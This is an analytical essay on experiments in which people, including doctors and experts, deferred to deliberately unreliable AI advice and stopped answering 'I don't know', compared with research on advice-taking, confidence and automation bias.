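With an equally good adviser, moving a third of the way toward their advice captures most of the benefit, and adopting it outright is no better than ignoring it, but with a much better adviser, adopting it outright beats averaging. So whether adopting advice outright (a weight of 1) is a mistake depends on how good the adviser is, or how good you have reason to think they are.

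People often give good advisers too little weight. Researchers at Capraro's university, Milano-Bicocca, gave participants several advisers, including a "double" with characteristics similar to the participant's own. According to the university's *AI gives us access to plenty of advice*, the advice improved participants' performance, but by less than it could have. Participants overrated their own judgment and had trouble applying what they knew about an adviser to a particular case. They might accept that an adviser knew more than they did on average and still decide that this case was an exception. Telling participants how able they and the adviser were didn't solve the problem.

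Radiologists do something similar with AI. A researcher interviewed by the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy described an experiment with an AI that was more accurate than most of the radiologists. They moved towards its assessments, but not as far as they should have, and on average their accuracy did not improve. They were more accurate with the AI than without it when it was confident, but less accurate when it was uncertain.

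Marcoccia and colleagues say their participants "did the opposite" of the usual underweighting of advice. That comparison is shaky because the formula requires a first answer, and nobody in the film study gave one before the advice was available.

Recording participants' first answers would not have let the researchers calculate a weight for the AI's advice, because participants could not move partway from "cat" to "monkey". They had to pick one or the other, or abstain. The closest equivalent would have been to count how often participants dropped their first answer after seeing a different one from the AI.

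Many participants may also have had no opinion of their own to abandon. Even without AI, people often abstained, and some of the answers they did give must have been wild guesses. Someone who has no idea what Monica drives and types "Fiat 500" isn't giving their own view too little weight, because they don't have one.

Most research on advice also concerns human advisers. Baines, Dalal and colleagues found that nobody had yet published an interdisciplinary review comparing advice from AI with advice from people. It is therefore unclear whether a third is the right benchmark for a chatbot.

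### Weighing can end in complete adoption

Suppose you give your own guess a 30% chance of being right, which is about the average confidence of people without AI or stakes in Study 2. You think the AI is right 75% of the time, and it gives a different answer from yours. If your errors are unrelated to the AI's, and we ignore the small chance that you both make the same mistake, there are three possibilities:

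- The AI is right and you are wrong: 0.75 × 0.70 = 0.525
- You are right and the AI is wrong: 0.25 × 0.30 = 0.075
- Both of you are wrong: 0.25 × 0.70 = 0.175

These add up to 0.775. The AI's answer therefore has a 68% chance of being right (0.525/0.775), and yours has a 10% chance. Weighing the two answers properly leads you to type the AI's and feel much more confident than you did at the start. By the same arithmetic, the AI's answer is the better choice whenever you think the AI is more likely than you to be right.

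People do seem to make such comparisons. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) describes research in which people considered their confidence in both themselves and aids such as automated reminders when deciding whether to use the aids. Some work on AI-assisted decisions suggests that self-confidence matters more.

This weakens one of the preprint's arguments. Marcoccia and colleagues point out that conflicting information normally lowers people's confidence and should make them more likely to withhold an answer. Since the AI group became more confident and abstained less, they infer that people weren't weighing the advice against their own view. In the example above, the disagreement lowers your confidence in the AI's answer from 75% to 68%, but that is still more than double the 30% you started with. High confidence after a disagreement is a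 sign of poor weighing only if you had good reason to believe your own answer or little reason to trust the AI.

### What pure copying would have scored

We can test indirectly whether participants simply adopted the AI's answers by comparing the AI group's accuracy with what they would have scored by copying every reply (our calculation). If only the green turtle, out of the eighteen stored replies, earned a point, they would have scored 1/18 on average, or 5.6%. If the white *Beckham* uniform with the wrong trim always earned a point too, they would have scored 2/18, or 11.1%.

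Without stakes, the AI group scored 10.0% in Study 2, 10.5% in Study 3 and 7.2% in Study 4. All three scores are within the range for pure copying. If people had used the AI only when they would otherwise have abstained, they would have scored about 29% to 31%.

The range could be somewhat higher or lower. All three replies about Monica's vehicle name a make of car, and the coders accepted "a car". If everyone had shortened their answer that way, pure copying would have scored 28%, about the same as people scored without AI. Few people would shorten "Fiat 500" to "a car", but if one in ten did, the range would rise by nearly 2 points. In the other direction, Study 4's 7.2% is too far below 11.1% for chance to explain, so if people there were copying everything, the coders can't have accepted the white uniform every time.

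These scores are good evidence that people followed the AI on most questions, but they don't establish that people followed it on all of them. In Study 2, if copying earned the lower figure of 5.6%, someone who copied on 80% of the questions and did as well as the no-AI group on the rest would also score 10.0%. Participants asked for advice on 91% of the questions and couldn't copy a reply they hadn't seen, so on these assumptions they copied on between 80% and 91% of the questions.

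Marcoccia and colleagues do not report how many answers matched the AI's suggestion, which would be much better evidence than the accuracy scores. The comparison would be simple because the survey picked the replies at random. In Study 4, for example, about a third of the AI group should have read that Asenath has a monkey. If 90% of them typed "monkey" and hardly anyone else did, the reply caused those answers. The authors' data are online, so another researcher could do this count if the survey recorded which reply each person saw.

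Even an exact count of matches would only measure adoption, because it would include both people who considered the answer "monkey" for a minute before typing it and people who typed it immediately.

### Did people choose when to ignore the AI?

The cases where participants did not follow the AI may be more informative than the cases where they copied it. Someone who weighs advice will keep the answers they feel sure of and follow the AI on the rest, whereas someone who occasionally ignores the AI for an unrelated reason, such as impatience, will be no more likely to do so when they know the answer.

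We can estimate how accurate participants would have been if they had simply copied the AI's answer whenever they didn't ignore it. The estimate assumes that they ignored the AI at random and, when they did, behaved like the no-AI group. In Study 3 with stakes, people with AI abstained on 7.8% of questions, compared with 40.7% for people without it. That is 19% as often, so under these assumptions they ignored the AI on 19% of the questions and copied it on 81%. The questions where they ignored it would add about 5 percentage points to their accuracy, and the copied answers would add between 4.5 and 9. Their total accuracy would then be between 9.6% and 14.1%, but it was actually 16.0%.

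Here is the same calculation for each experiment that measured accuracy:

| Study | Stakes | Expected if people ignored the AI at random | Actual accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | No | 7.3% to 12.4% | 10.0% |
| 3 | No | 6.7% to 12.0% | 10.5% |
| 4 | No | 6.3% to 11.7% | 7.2% |
| 2 | Yes | 7.9% to 13.0% | 17.3% |
| 3 | Yes | 9.6% to 14.1% | 16.0% |
| 4 | Yes | 9.4% to 14.0% | 14.3% |

Without stakes, people showed no sign of being selective about when to ignore the AI, though the ranges are too wide to rule out a little selectivity. With stakes, people did better in all three experiments than they would have if they had ignored the AI at random, clearly in Study 2 and only barely in Study 4. Most likely, they kept some answers they had reason to believe, which is what weighing advice involves. In Studies 2 and 3, they may have done this partly by not asking for advice on questions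 they thought they could answer. A few may instead have looked up the answer.

"Outsourcing the judgment altogether" therefore fits the participants without stakes much better than those with stakes. The phrase also fits their requests for advice in Study 2. They asked about 91% of the questions, although people without AI attempted 83%. Even if they asked about every question they would not have attempted alone, they must also have asked about at least 89% of those they would have attempted (our calculation). *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* describes research finding that people are usually less likely to ask others for advice when they feel confident in their own abilities. Here, though, asking took a single click, and most people weren't very confident before they asked.

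### Was it sensible to trust the AI?

Even if participants simply adopted the AI's answers, that may have been reasonable. The paper describes no warning that the AI was unreliable, and the chatbots people use every day are often right. Without AI and with no money at stake, people were right about 28% of the time, so participants would have done better by copying any AI that was right more often than that. Tests in the study also showed that better models could answer most of the questions correctly.

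Adopting an AI's answers is risky but often helps. Dolan (2026) reports in *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to "cognitive surrender," study finds* that doing so made people in Shaw and Nave's experiments more accurate when the AI was right and much less accurate when it was wrong. In the film study, the AI was nearly always wrong, so participants could experience only the downside of adopting its answers.

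Marcoccia and colleagues reply that the drop in abstention "cannot be read as sensible delegation to a reliable tool", which is true in the sense that the tool wasn't reliable.

Whether a decision was sensible depends on what the person knew when they made it. Taking an umbrella is sensible when rain is forecast, even if the day turns out dry. The experiments show that relying on this AI led to wrong answers, but they can't show that people were foolish to rely on it, because participants weren't told that the AI had been made unreliable. Testing that would require knowing how accurate participants expected the AI to be and what experience that expectation was based on, and the paper reports neither.

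Some evidence suggests that people expect too much of AI. UC Irvine's *People overestimate reliability of AI-assisted language tools* (2025) describes a study led by the cognitive scientist Mark Steyvers, in which people generally overestimated the accuracy of language models' answers. Steyvers calls the difference between what models know and what people think they know the "calibration gap". So some of the participants' trust was probably already misplaced, but correcting it might not have changed their answers. Someone who thinks the AI is right 80% of the time when the true figure is 60% should be less sure of its answer, but should still choose it over a guess with a 30% chance of being right.

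The defense is weaker for people who knew the answer. It is reasonable to replace a guess with the AI's answer, but someone who clearly remembers a cat has good reason to accept the AI's answer of "monkey" only if they trust the AI more than their own memory.

People who remembered the films could also spot mistakes in the AI's replies. In one stored reply, Monica is played by Monica Bellucci and drives an Alfa Romeo, but the actress is actually Paola Cortellesi. Another gives Agatha a pentagram-shaped birthmark on her neck, but in the film it is on her face and shaped like Mexico. Anyone who noticed such a mistake had good reason to doubt the rest of the reply, and perhaps the next one too. But someone who had never seen the films would have found nothing wrong, and each participant saw at most one stored reply per question, so they couldn't notice that the AI had contradicted itself.

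Outsourcing can be sensible. Most people outsource their plumbing, and few of them weigh the plumber's opinion against their own. Capraro's remark could accurately describe what participants did even if they had good reason to do it.

### Do people defer to AI on everything?

People are more selective about AI advice in some other settings. In research described in the University of Michigan's *Will people take advice from AI to make important decisions?*, participants strongly preferred human experts' advice to AI's, seemingly more so in health care than in finance. They were also more likely to follow a human expert's recommendation in health care than in finance, but followed AI equally often in both. A second study asked people for an initial judgment on a risky medical or financial decision before showing them advice from an AI or a human expert, which makes it possible to tell whether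 they changed their minds.

People's preferences about hypothetical decisions may be weak evidence of what they do with an answer already in front of them. The participants in the film study had no human expert to choose instead of the AI, and they had little or nothing to lose from a wrong answer.

Expertise doesn't reliably prevent deference either. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, had 50 practitioners of causal inference (working out what causes what from data) analyze a dataset with an AI agent and recommend a policy. The agent was Claude Code, according to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026). At each of four analytical decisions, the experts had two defensible options. The agent made the best honest case for one of them, picked by a coin flip the experts didn't know about.

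Participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time. If they had ignored the agent, the figure would have been about 50%, because the coin was equally likely to select the option they wanted or the other one. When they had already taken a side, the agent's preference made them 53 percentage points more likely to switch. This is direct evidence, which the film study did not provide, that advice displaced opinions people already held.

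Deferring did less harm here than in the film study, because both options were defensible. It was also harder to distinguish from persuasion, because the agent gave real arguments and an expert who found them convincing would have been right to follow them. When Herdağdelen and colleagues later asked participants to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's talking points, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half said the final recommendation was more their own than the agent's.

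## What changed in people's sense of what they know?

People with AI advice were much more confident in their answers, and that alone might explain why they stopped saying "I don't know". Marcoccia and colleagues instead favor the explanation that a fluent answer from an AI lowers the confidence people need before they will reply.

### How people decide whether to answer

Koriat and Goldsmith (1996), in *Monitoring and Control Processes in the Strategic Regulation of Memory Accuracy*, break the decision into four steps:

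1. The person comes up with the best candidate answer they can find.
2. They judge how likely it is to be right.
3. They compare that probability with an answering threshold, which depends on what they gain by being right and lose by being wrong.
4. They give the answer if the probability reaches the threshold, and otherwise withhold it.

Asked about the turtle in *Momo*, someone who has never seen the film might think "green, like most turtles" and give that a 40% chance of being right. With 10 cents at stake, answering pays only if that chance is above 50%, so they write "I don't know".

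Now suppose the AI tells them the turtle is grey. If they think the AI is usually right, they might give "grey" a 75% chance and type it. Their candidate and their confidence have changed, but their threshold is still 50%. Or their threshold might drop because an answer is already on the screen, so that they type "grey" even though they give it only a 40% chance.

Koriat and Goldsmith tested the model on 71 students at the University of Haifa, who took the same 60-question general-knowledge test twice. The first time, they had to answer every question, guessing if necessary, and rate the chance that each answer was right. The second time, they could skip questions. Some students won one shekel for each right answer and lost one for each wrong answer, while others lost ten for each wrong answer. For each student, the researchers looked for the confidence threshold that best separated the answers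 the student gave from those the student withheld.

These thresholds fitted 92% of the students' decisions. The average threshold was 61% when gains and losses were equal, and 84% when a mistake cost ten times as much. Among students who faced equal gains and losses and wrote their own answers, as people did in the film study, the average was 50%, exactly what the payment rule called for. Skipping questions raised the accuracy of this group's submitted answers from about 47% to 76%, but the students also withheld some right answers.

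### A lower threshold or more confidence?

The AI in the film study must have made people think their answers were more likely to be right, because a lower threshold for answering can't fully explain the results. Lowering the threshold lets through answers that people are less sure of, so their average confidence in the answers they give should fall. Koriat and Goldsmith's students fit this pattern. Those who faced the larger penalty were on average 93% confident in the answers they submitted, compared with 84% for those who faced the smaller one. In Study 2 of the film experiments, people with AI answered nearly everything, yet their average confidence in those answers was about twice that of people without AI.

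Participants rated their confidence after answering, so the lower threshold for answering may have come before the confidence. Someone might type an answer on a whim and then rate it highly to justify having typed it. But people without AI also rated their answers after typing them, and their ratings stayed low.

Greater confidence might even be the whole explanation. With money at stake, average confidence was 37.7 without AI and 73.5 with it. Someone with a threshold of 50% and average confidence for their group would always abstain without AI and always answer with it, even if the AI didn't change their threshold.

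Koriat and Goldsmith's second experiment is a precedent for this kind of failure. They gave 30 students a test that mixed ordinary questions with deceptive ones, such as the capital of Australia, which many people confidently believe is Sydney. On the deceptive questions, students' average confidence was 32%, but only 12% of their answers were right. On the ordinary ones, they were 31% confident and 28% right. The estimated confidence they required before submitting an answer was about the same for both kinds of question, at 63% and 68%. They relied on their confidence to decide what to submit even where it was almost useless as a guide. An AI that supplies a plausible wrong answer may make an ordinary film question deceptive in the same way.

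People's average confidence in Study 2 varied a lot, however. Among people with AI and money at stake, we estimate from the standard errors in the study's tables that roughly one in six had an average confidence below 50. If everyone with AI and money at stake had abstained whenever their confidence was below 50, they would probably have abstained on far more than 1.8% of the questions. So some people with AI must have answered when their own ratings implied that answering didn't pay.

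But many people without AI did the same. By the same estimate, nearly two-thirds of those with money at stake had an average confidence below 50, yet the group abstained on only 21% of the questions. Both estimates assume that people's averages roughly followed a bell curve. Thresholds in the film study therefore seem to have been low even without AI, and we can't tell from these figures whether the AI lowered them further.

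To find out, researchers would need to compare how often people with and without AI abstain at the same level of confidence. Suppose people without AI withhold 60% of the answers they consider 20% to 40% likely to be right. If people with AI also withhold 60% of such answers, their threshold for answering hasn't changed, and they abstain less only because they have fewer doubtful answers. If they withhold just 10%, AI has lowered their threshold.

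Koriat and Goldsmith's procedure would provide these data. Everyone would have to give an answer and rate it, with or without AI, then choose which answers to submit for money. *No Special K!* (2007) offers another method. The researchers varied the penalty for wrong answers to questions from the SAT, an American college admissions test, and analyzed the results with signal detection theory. This measures separately how well people can tell their right answers from their wrong ones and how willing they are to submit an answer at all.

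Study 2's data would allow a rougher check. If people with AI rated hardly any of their answers below 30, a lower threshold could have affected very few of them. If they submitted many answers with such low ratings and almost never abstained, a lower threshold would look much more likely. Comparing them with people without AI is difficult because nobody knows what a rating means when it follows "I don't know".

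### Trust, the cost of committing, and fluency

Marcoccia and colleagues leave open why abstention fell. They suggest that people may trust the AI, that having an answer available may make people feel they have less to lose by committing to one, or that fluent text may suppress the doubt that would normally make them pause.

Trust works by raising confidence. If trust explains why people with AI advice abstain less, those who think the AI is bad at film trivia should abstain about as often as people who have no AI. The writing style shouldn't matter much, and a scribbled note from the film's director should reduce abstention at least as much as a polished paragraph from a chatbot.

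People might need less confidence before answering if they feel that a mistake is the AI's fault, or that they may as well type the answer in front of them. They would then submit answers they thought were unlikely to be right, and would abstain more if they had to defend their answers to someone. The high ratings in Study 2 make this a poor explanation for most of the effect, though it might apply to the people who answered despite low confidence.

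According to the fluency explanation, people notice their ignorance partly because answering feels hard. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) describes research suggesting that instant, fluent AI answers weaken these signals of difficulty, especially for novices, who then accept answers they would otherwise have checked. If so, the wording should matter even when the source and the answer stay the same. A reply that just says "monkey" should leave more people saying "I don't know" than one that describes a female capuchin kept as a companion. Making people write down a guess before they see the AI's answer should also help, because they would feel the difficulty first.

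Fluency is the closest of the three to "epistemia", which means accepting an AI's output because it sounds plausible instead of checking it. The researchers add that a language model must always produce some output and doesn't suspend judgment, so people who delegate a judgment to one may not suspend judgment either.

The film study is consistent with epistemia but doesn't test it. Even if participants never checked the AI's answers, the reason could be trust in the source rather than fluent wording. Most people accept a train time on the railway's website without checking it because they trust the railway, however the timetable is worded. All eighteen stored replies were fluent and sounded sure, so there were no clumsy or hesitant ones to compare them with. The two explanations may also overlap, since people might trust a chatbot partly because it writes well.

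### Does outside information make people feel knowledgeable?

Researchers found something similar with search engines years before chatbots became popular. In 2015, Fisher, Goddu and Keil reported from nine experiments that searching online leads people to count information on the internet as part of their own knowledge. People who had searched overrated how well they could explain things.

The act of searching seems to affect people's confidence, as well as the information they find. Eliseev and Marsh (2023), in *Understanding why searching the internet inflates confidence in explanatory ability*, replicated the effect in four experiments that included a comparison with people who read the same explanations without searching for them. Those who had searched rated their ability to explain higher.

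Marcoccia and colleagues connect these results to transactive memory, the way couples or coworkers divide up what they remember. One person remembers the birthdays and the other the passwords, and each may come to feel that they know both. The researchers think AI could be riskier than a search engine, because a search may turn up sources that disagree, while a chatbot gives one decisive answer.

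If asking an AI works like searching, people should become more confident when they request an answer than when it appears automatically. The film experiments can't test this, because participants in Study 4, where the advice appeared automatically, didn't rate their confidence. If a future experiment found that automatic advice raised confidence much less than requested advice but cut abstention just as much, that would be good evidence for a lower confidence threshold for answering.

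*AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024) examined how well people judge their own performance when an AI helps them. In the first study, 246 people solved 20 logic problems from the American Law School Admission Test and had to consult ChatGPT at least once on each. They scored about 3 points higher than people who had taken the same test without AI in earlier research, but overestimated their scores by about 4 points. People with more technical knowledge of AI were more confident but judged their performance less accurately.

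The second study, with 452 people, included a group without AI and produced the same pattern. According to *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, an article from the Finnish research institute HIIT, the researchers promised extra pay for accurate self-assessment. Most participants rarely sent ChatGPT more than one message per problem and often just pasted in the question and accepted the reply.

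On tests like this, the weakest performers usually overestimate themselves the most, which psychologists call the Dunning–Kruger effect. That pattern disappeared when people used AI. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026), a commentary on this research, suggests that this is because people who use AI can no longer judge their ability well from their work. The quality of people's work is a fairly good sign of their ability when they work without tools, but a novice using AI can produce work that looks like an expert's.

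The people in the first logic study got about 13 of the 20 problems right and believed they had got about 17 right, which is 65% against 85% (our calculation). In Study 2 of the film experiments, people with AI and no stakes were right 10% of the time and gave an average confidence rating of 76. Accuracy differed by 55 points between the two studies, while confidence differed by only about 9. The comparison is rough because the tasks and measures were different, and people often overestimate themselves without any AI. Still, we would expect this pattern if people start with a high opinion of AI and cannot tell when it is wrong.

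### Confidence in oneself or in the AI?

After each question in Study 2, participants saw the words "How confident are you about your answer?" Someone who had copied "monkey" could honestly choose 80 because they trusted the AI, while believing they knew nothing about the film. Someone else could choose 80 because, after reading the AI's reply, they felt they had known the answer all along. Both would give the same rating, but only the second person has an inflated sense of their own knowledge.

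The internet search experiments asked people about their own ability to explain things, so the film study's ratings don't directly extend that work. To make the ratings comparable, the researchers could have asked people how likely they would have been to get the question right alone, or how well they expected to do on six new film questions without help.

Clara Colombatto, Sean Rintel and Lev Tankelevitch did measure people's confidence in themselves and in the AI separately, in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*. In their first experiment, 200 people in the United States planned four events, such as a camping trip and a dinner party, and could request advice that the researchers had generated beforehand with GPT-4. Before and after each plan, participants rated their confidence in their own planning and in the AI's information on scales from 1 to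 7.

Participants requested advice for 81% of the events, and were more likely to request it when they had more confidence in the AI or less in themselves. Afterwards, people who asked for advice had gained more confidence in the AI, and less in themselves, than people who declined it. But the two groups may have differed already, so this comparison can't show that the advice caused the change.

In the second experiment, the researchers therefore assigned the advice at random. Of 300 people, 146 saw AI advice for the second and third of four events, and 154 planned all four alone. The advice raised confidence in the AI's information by about a quarter of a standard deviation, a fairly small but clear effect.

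Colombatto and colleagues conclude that the advice also raised people's confidence in themselves, but the evidence for this is weak. Among people who began with average self-confidence, later ratings were the same with and without advice (p = .999). With advice, later ratings followed earlier ones less closely (p = .042), so people who started out unsure ended up slightly surer than they did without it, and people who started out sure ended up slightly less sure. The advice also did not affect how confident people felt about the fourth event, which everyone planned alone.

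Another experiment also found little sign that AI inflates people's view of their own ability. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), 704 people in five groups predicted their scores on a six-question final test. On average, every group underestimated its score, by 0.93 points in the group without AI and 0.53 in the group that had AI with no added feedback or rewards. The differences among the groups could be due to chance (p = .219). The groups were also about equally good at giving right answers higher confidence ratings than wrong ones.

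None of these tasks closely resembles the film quiz. A plan for a camping trip has no single right answer, and Colombatto and colleagues told participants that AI systems can make mistakes. Still, the results make it more likely that the ratings of 76 in Study 2 mostly reflected participants' confidence in the AI, and that their opinion of their own film knowledge changed much less.

If so, the disappearance of "I don't know" may be weaker evidence about self-knowledge than it seems. A participant could be aware that they didn't know what pet Asenath has and still type "monkey" because they thought the AI knew. Even "I don't know, but the AI says a monkey" would presumably have counted as an answer.

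## Is this automation bias, and do other experiments find the same?

Copying a wrong answer from an AI looks like automation bias, but the usual definition fits only some of what people did in the film study. In other experiments, students, doctors and professional analysts also followed bad or arbitrary advice from machines. Those experiments did not measure whether the advice stopped people from saying "I don't know".

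### Errors of commission and omission

Much of the early research on automation bias came from aviation. In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka counts acting on an aid's wrong instruction as a commission error only if the person failed to check it against other available information, or followed it even though that information contradicted it.

Skitka looked for omission and commission errors in 80 students who flew eight simulated flights. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, and had to press the right button whenever they passed a point on a map or a gauge went into the red. Half the students had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The aid missed six of the 100 events and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The students who had it knew that it could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

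Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events that it didn't announce, compared with 0.18 for students without an aid. They also obeyed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although the gauges or the map contradicted every one. Only one student obeyed none of them, and nearly a quarter obeyed all six. On average, the students underestimated the aid, guessing that its instructions were right 82% of the time when the actual figure was 94%.

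The aid still helped overall. Students with it responded correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events, and students without it to 83.7. But on the twelve events where the aid failed, students without it got about 11.8 right and students with it only 5.6 (our calculation). The film study consists almost entirely of cases like those twelve, where the aid fails.

Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review explains these errors largely in terms of attention. People doing several tasks at once pay less attention to whatever the automation usually handles well, which the review calls complacency. They may never look at the gauge, or may look without taking in what it shows. Both experts and beginners do this.

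### Where the film study fits

Participants in the film quiz had no gauges to check the AI's answers against. Someone who remembered Asenath's cat could compare "monkey," the AI's answer, with that memory, but someone who had never seen the film could check it only on the internet. Marcoccia and colleagues did not record whether people looked elsewhere, so they acknowledge that they can't draw conclusions about vigilance.

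The closest thing to commission errors in the film study is the correct answers that people lost, which came to at least 16 in every 100 responses in Study 2 without stakes. Almost as many wrong answers replaced an "I don't know". The people who gave these wrong answers probably hadn't overlooked anything, because the AI's reply was the only evidence they had. If they made a mistake, it was treating that reply as good enough evidence to answer.

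Skitka wanted to know whether people make commission errors because they don't look at the other information, or because they see it and give it too little weight. We can't tell from the film study, because most people in it had so little other information. She also considered whether people prefer acting to doing nothing. That preference can't explain the gap between the AI and no-AI groups, because people without AI could also choose between typing a guess and abstaining, and they often abstained.

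Omission errors have no obvious counterpart in the quiz, since the stored replies always offered an answer. There may be a looser one, because someone who expects an AI to signal uncertainty could take an unhedged answer to be reliable. Skitka's students seem to have made a similar inference when they assumed that no alert from the aid meant nothing needed their attention.

Divided attention is also a poor explanation for the quiz results, because participants saw one short question at a time and had no joystick to operate while they answered.

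### Does accountability work like money?

Marcoccia and colleagues compare the effect of money in their film study with the results of a 2000 experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick. In that experiment, people held accountable for accuracy relied less on an automated aid and made fewer commission errors. In the film study, people with money at stake likewise requested the AI's advice less often and went against it more often.

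But being accountable usually means expecting to justify a decision to somebody. Participants in the film study could lose 10 cents, but they didn't have to explain to anyone why they had typed "monkey". Accountability might therefore have a larger effect than the stakes did, although the evidence on its effect with automated aids is mixed.

Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias*, had pilots fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. Making the pilots accountable did not significantly change their performance. Pilots who already felt accountable made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful people. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified targets in a simulated combat task with an aid that was right 60% or 80% of the time. Students made more mistakes with the less reliable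 aid, unless the researchers had made them accountable.

In both tasks, a worried participant could look at the instruments or the picture again. In the film quiz, a worried participant who had never seen the film could only abstain, unless they were willing to search online.

### What abstention adds as a measure

Researchers usually measure over-reliance by counting how often people accept wrong advice. That count requires an answer key, and it doesn't distinguish people who reject the advice and guess from people who reject it and say "I don't know". Suppose two groups each accept 80% of an AI's wrong answers. For the other 20%, people in one group make wrong guesses of their own, and people in the other write "I don't know". The groups rely on the AI equally and score equally badly, but only the second group acts on its doubts, which in a hospital might lead to another test.

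Marcoccia and colleagues therefore propose abstention as a "complementary index of over-reliance" that reflects whether people engaged with their own uncertainty. Researchers can also use it on questions with no agreed answer, because they can count "I don't know" responses without knowing who was right.

The measure only makes sense where abstaining is a real option. It wasn't in Skitka's flights, where doing nothing when a gauge went into the red was an error. A fall in abstention is a problem only if the new answers are poor or people are too sure of them, so researchers also need to measure accuracy or confidence.

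### Shaw and Nave's puzzles

The study closest to this one is Shaw and Nave's work on cognitive surrender, which involved 1,372 people across three experiments and a small online replication. It used puzzles from an expanded version of the Cognitive Reflection Test. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1 more than the ball, and the task is to find the price of the ball. Most people think of 10 cents, but the answer is 5 cents.

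In the first experiment, 359 people solved the puzzles in a laboratory, 121 of them alone and 238 with the optional chatbot. The chatbot was GPT-4o with hidden instructions to be right on some puzzles and wrong on others, and it gave a short explanation either way. Participants consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones.

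People working alone got 45.8% of the puzzles right. People with the chatbot got 71.0% right when it was set to be correct and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. These figures include puzzles on which they never opened the chatbot. They adopted the wrong answer on about 42% of all the puzzles with a faulty chatbot (our calculation). In the film study, people with nothing at stake probably copied the AI on 80% or more of the questions.

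The results probably differ because people can check the answer to a puzzle. Anyone who doubts that the ball costs 10 cents can add up the prices and see that they come to $1.20. The puzzle experiment is also a better example of commission errors than the film quiz, because people accepted wrong answers that they could have checked.

Confidence rose in both studies, and ended up in nearly the same place:

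| Study | Average confidence without AI | With AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shaw and Nave, first experiment | 65.3 | 77.0 |
| Film study, Study 2 without stakes | 29.6 | 75.9 |

The comparison is rough because Shaw and Nave asked for one overall rating at the end, while the film study asked after every question. But the much larger rise in the film study seems mostly due to its low starting point. The puzzles make people feel they know the answer when they don't, whereas people asked about Monica's car mostly realize they have no idea. In Shaw and Nave's experiment, confidence did not fall significantly among people who happened to get more wrong answers from the chatbot.

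Shaw and Nave found that people who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers, with the odds about 3.5 times as high for each standard deviation increase in trust. This gives some support to the idea that people stop abstaining because they trust AI, an explanation that Marcoccia and colleagues left open. But trusting people may also differ from others in ways that Shaw and Nave didn't measure. People who did better on a short intelligence test were less likely to follow wrong answers.

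In the second experiment, some of the 485 participants had only 30 seconds per puzzle. They solved fewer puzzles than people with unlimited time but followed wrong advice about as often (72.3% against 74.6%). So hurrying doesn't seem to explain why people defer.

In the third experiment, with 450 people, pay and immediate feedback doubled how often people overrode wrong advice. People with pay and feedback also followed right advice slightly more often, 92.2% of the time compared with 87.6%, so they had become better at telling good advice from bad rather than more suspicious of advice in general.

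Their accuracy makes the improvement look less impressive. Each person also solved one puzzle without the chatbot, which gives a baseline:

| Group | Correct without the chatbot | Correct with a faulty chatbot | Share of correct answers lost (our calculation) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No pay or feedback | 42.4% | 30.7% | 28% |
| Pay and feedback | 64.2% | 45.5% | 29% |

Pay and feedback made people much better at the puzzles, but a faulty chatbot still reduced their correct answers by the same proportion. They may have overridden it more often mainly because more of them had worked out the right answer. This is a rough estimate because each person had only one baseline puzzle.

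Shaw and Nave regard cognitive surrender as broader than automation bias. They use "automation bias" to refer to particular errors, whereas someone who surrenders stops deliberating altogether and may come to think of the AI's reasoning as their own. This is a claim about how people think, but Shaw and Nave's experiments, like the film study, mainly measured participants' answers and confidence.

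Shaw and Nave varied the AI's accuracy, which the film study did not, but they did not measure abstention. People working alone got 54% of the puzzles wrong, but they were so sure of their answers that they probably would have withheld few of the wrong ones.

### Doctors

*When you work with intelligent machines* (Bihorac, 2026) describes a randomized trial that Ihsan Qazi and colleagues ran in Pakistan with 44 physicians. All had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its answers. Each worked through six written cases and could consult ChatGPT. The researchers planted errors in ChatGPT's suggestions for three of the six cases for half of the physicians, while the rest saw only accurate suggestions.

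Physicians given the flawed advice scored an average of 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those given accurate advice. If the planted errors didn't lower scores on the three cases without errors, the gap on the three cases with errors would be about 23 points (our calculation). Physicians could choose whether to consult the AI, and about 70% in both groups did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

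In one case, a 55-year-old woman had trouble swallowing, drooping eyelids and weakness that worsened during the day. Her blood contained antibodies associated with myasthenia gravis, a disease that disrupts the signals between nerves and muscles. The AI suggested ALS, which is usually fatal, and cited a test of her muscles' electrical activity that the physicians had never received. The AI in the film study also invented supporting details, but these physicians had an antibody result that pointed to a different disease. Any who accepted ALS therefore made a commission error in the full sense.

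The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice was worse than none. The choice of comparison affects the size of the effect. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, accuracy with wrong advice was nearly 40 points lower than with right advice, but only 14 points lower than without a chatbot. The rest of the gap was the benefit of good advice. The trial also can't show whether the course helped, because everybody took it.

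An earlier study does have an unaided baseline. In 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 clinicians in 13 American states to assess patients with acute respiratory failure. According to Bihorac, their accuracy fell by 11.3 percentage points when they saw predictions from a systematically biased AI. Showing them which parts of the chest X-ray the AI had used gave them a way to catch its mistakes, but recovered little of the lost accuracy.

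The evidence so far is discouraging for one possible remedy, asking doctors to commit to a judgment first. Bihorac describes an experiment in which 48 physicians listened to recorded heart sounds while an AI became steadily less reliable. Recording their own judgment first did not improve their overall accuracy.

### Analysts and questions without a right answer

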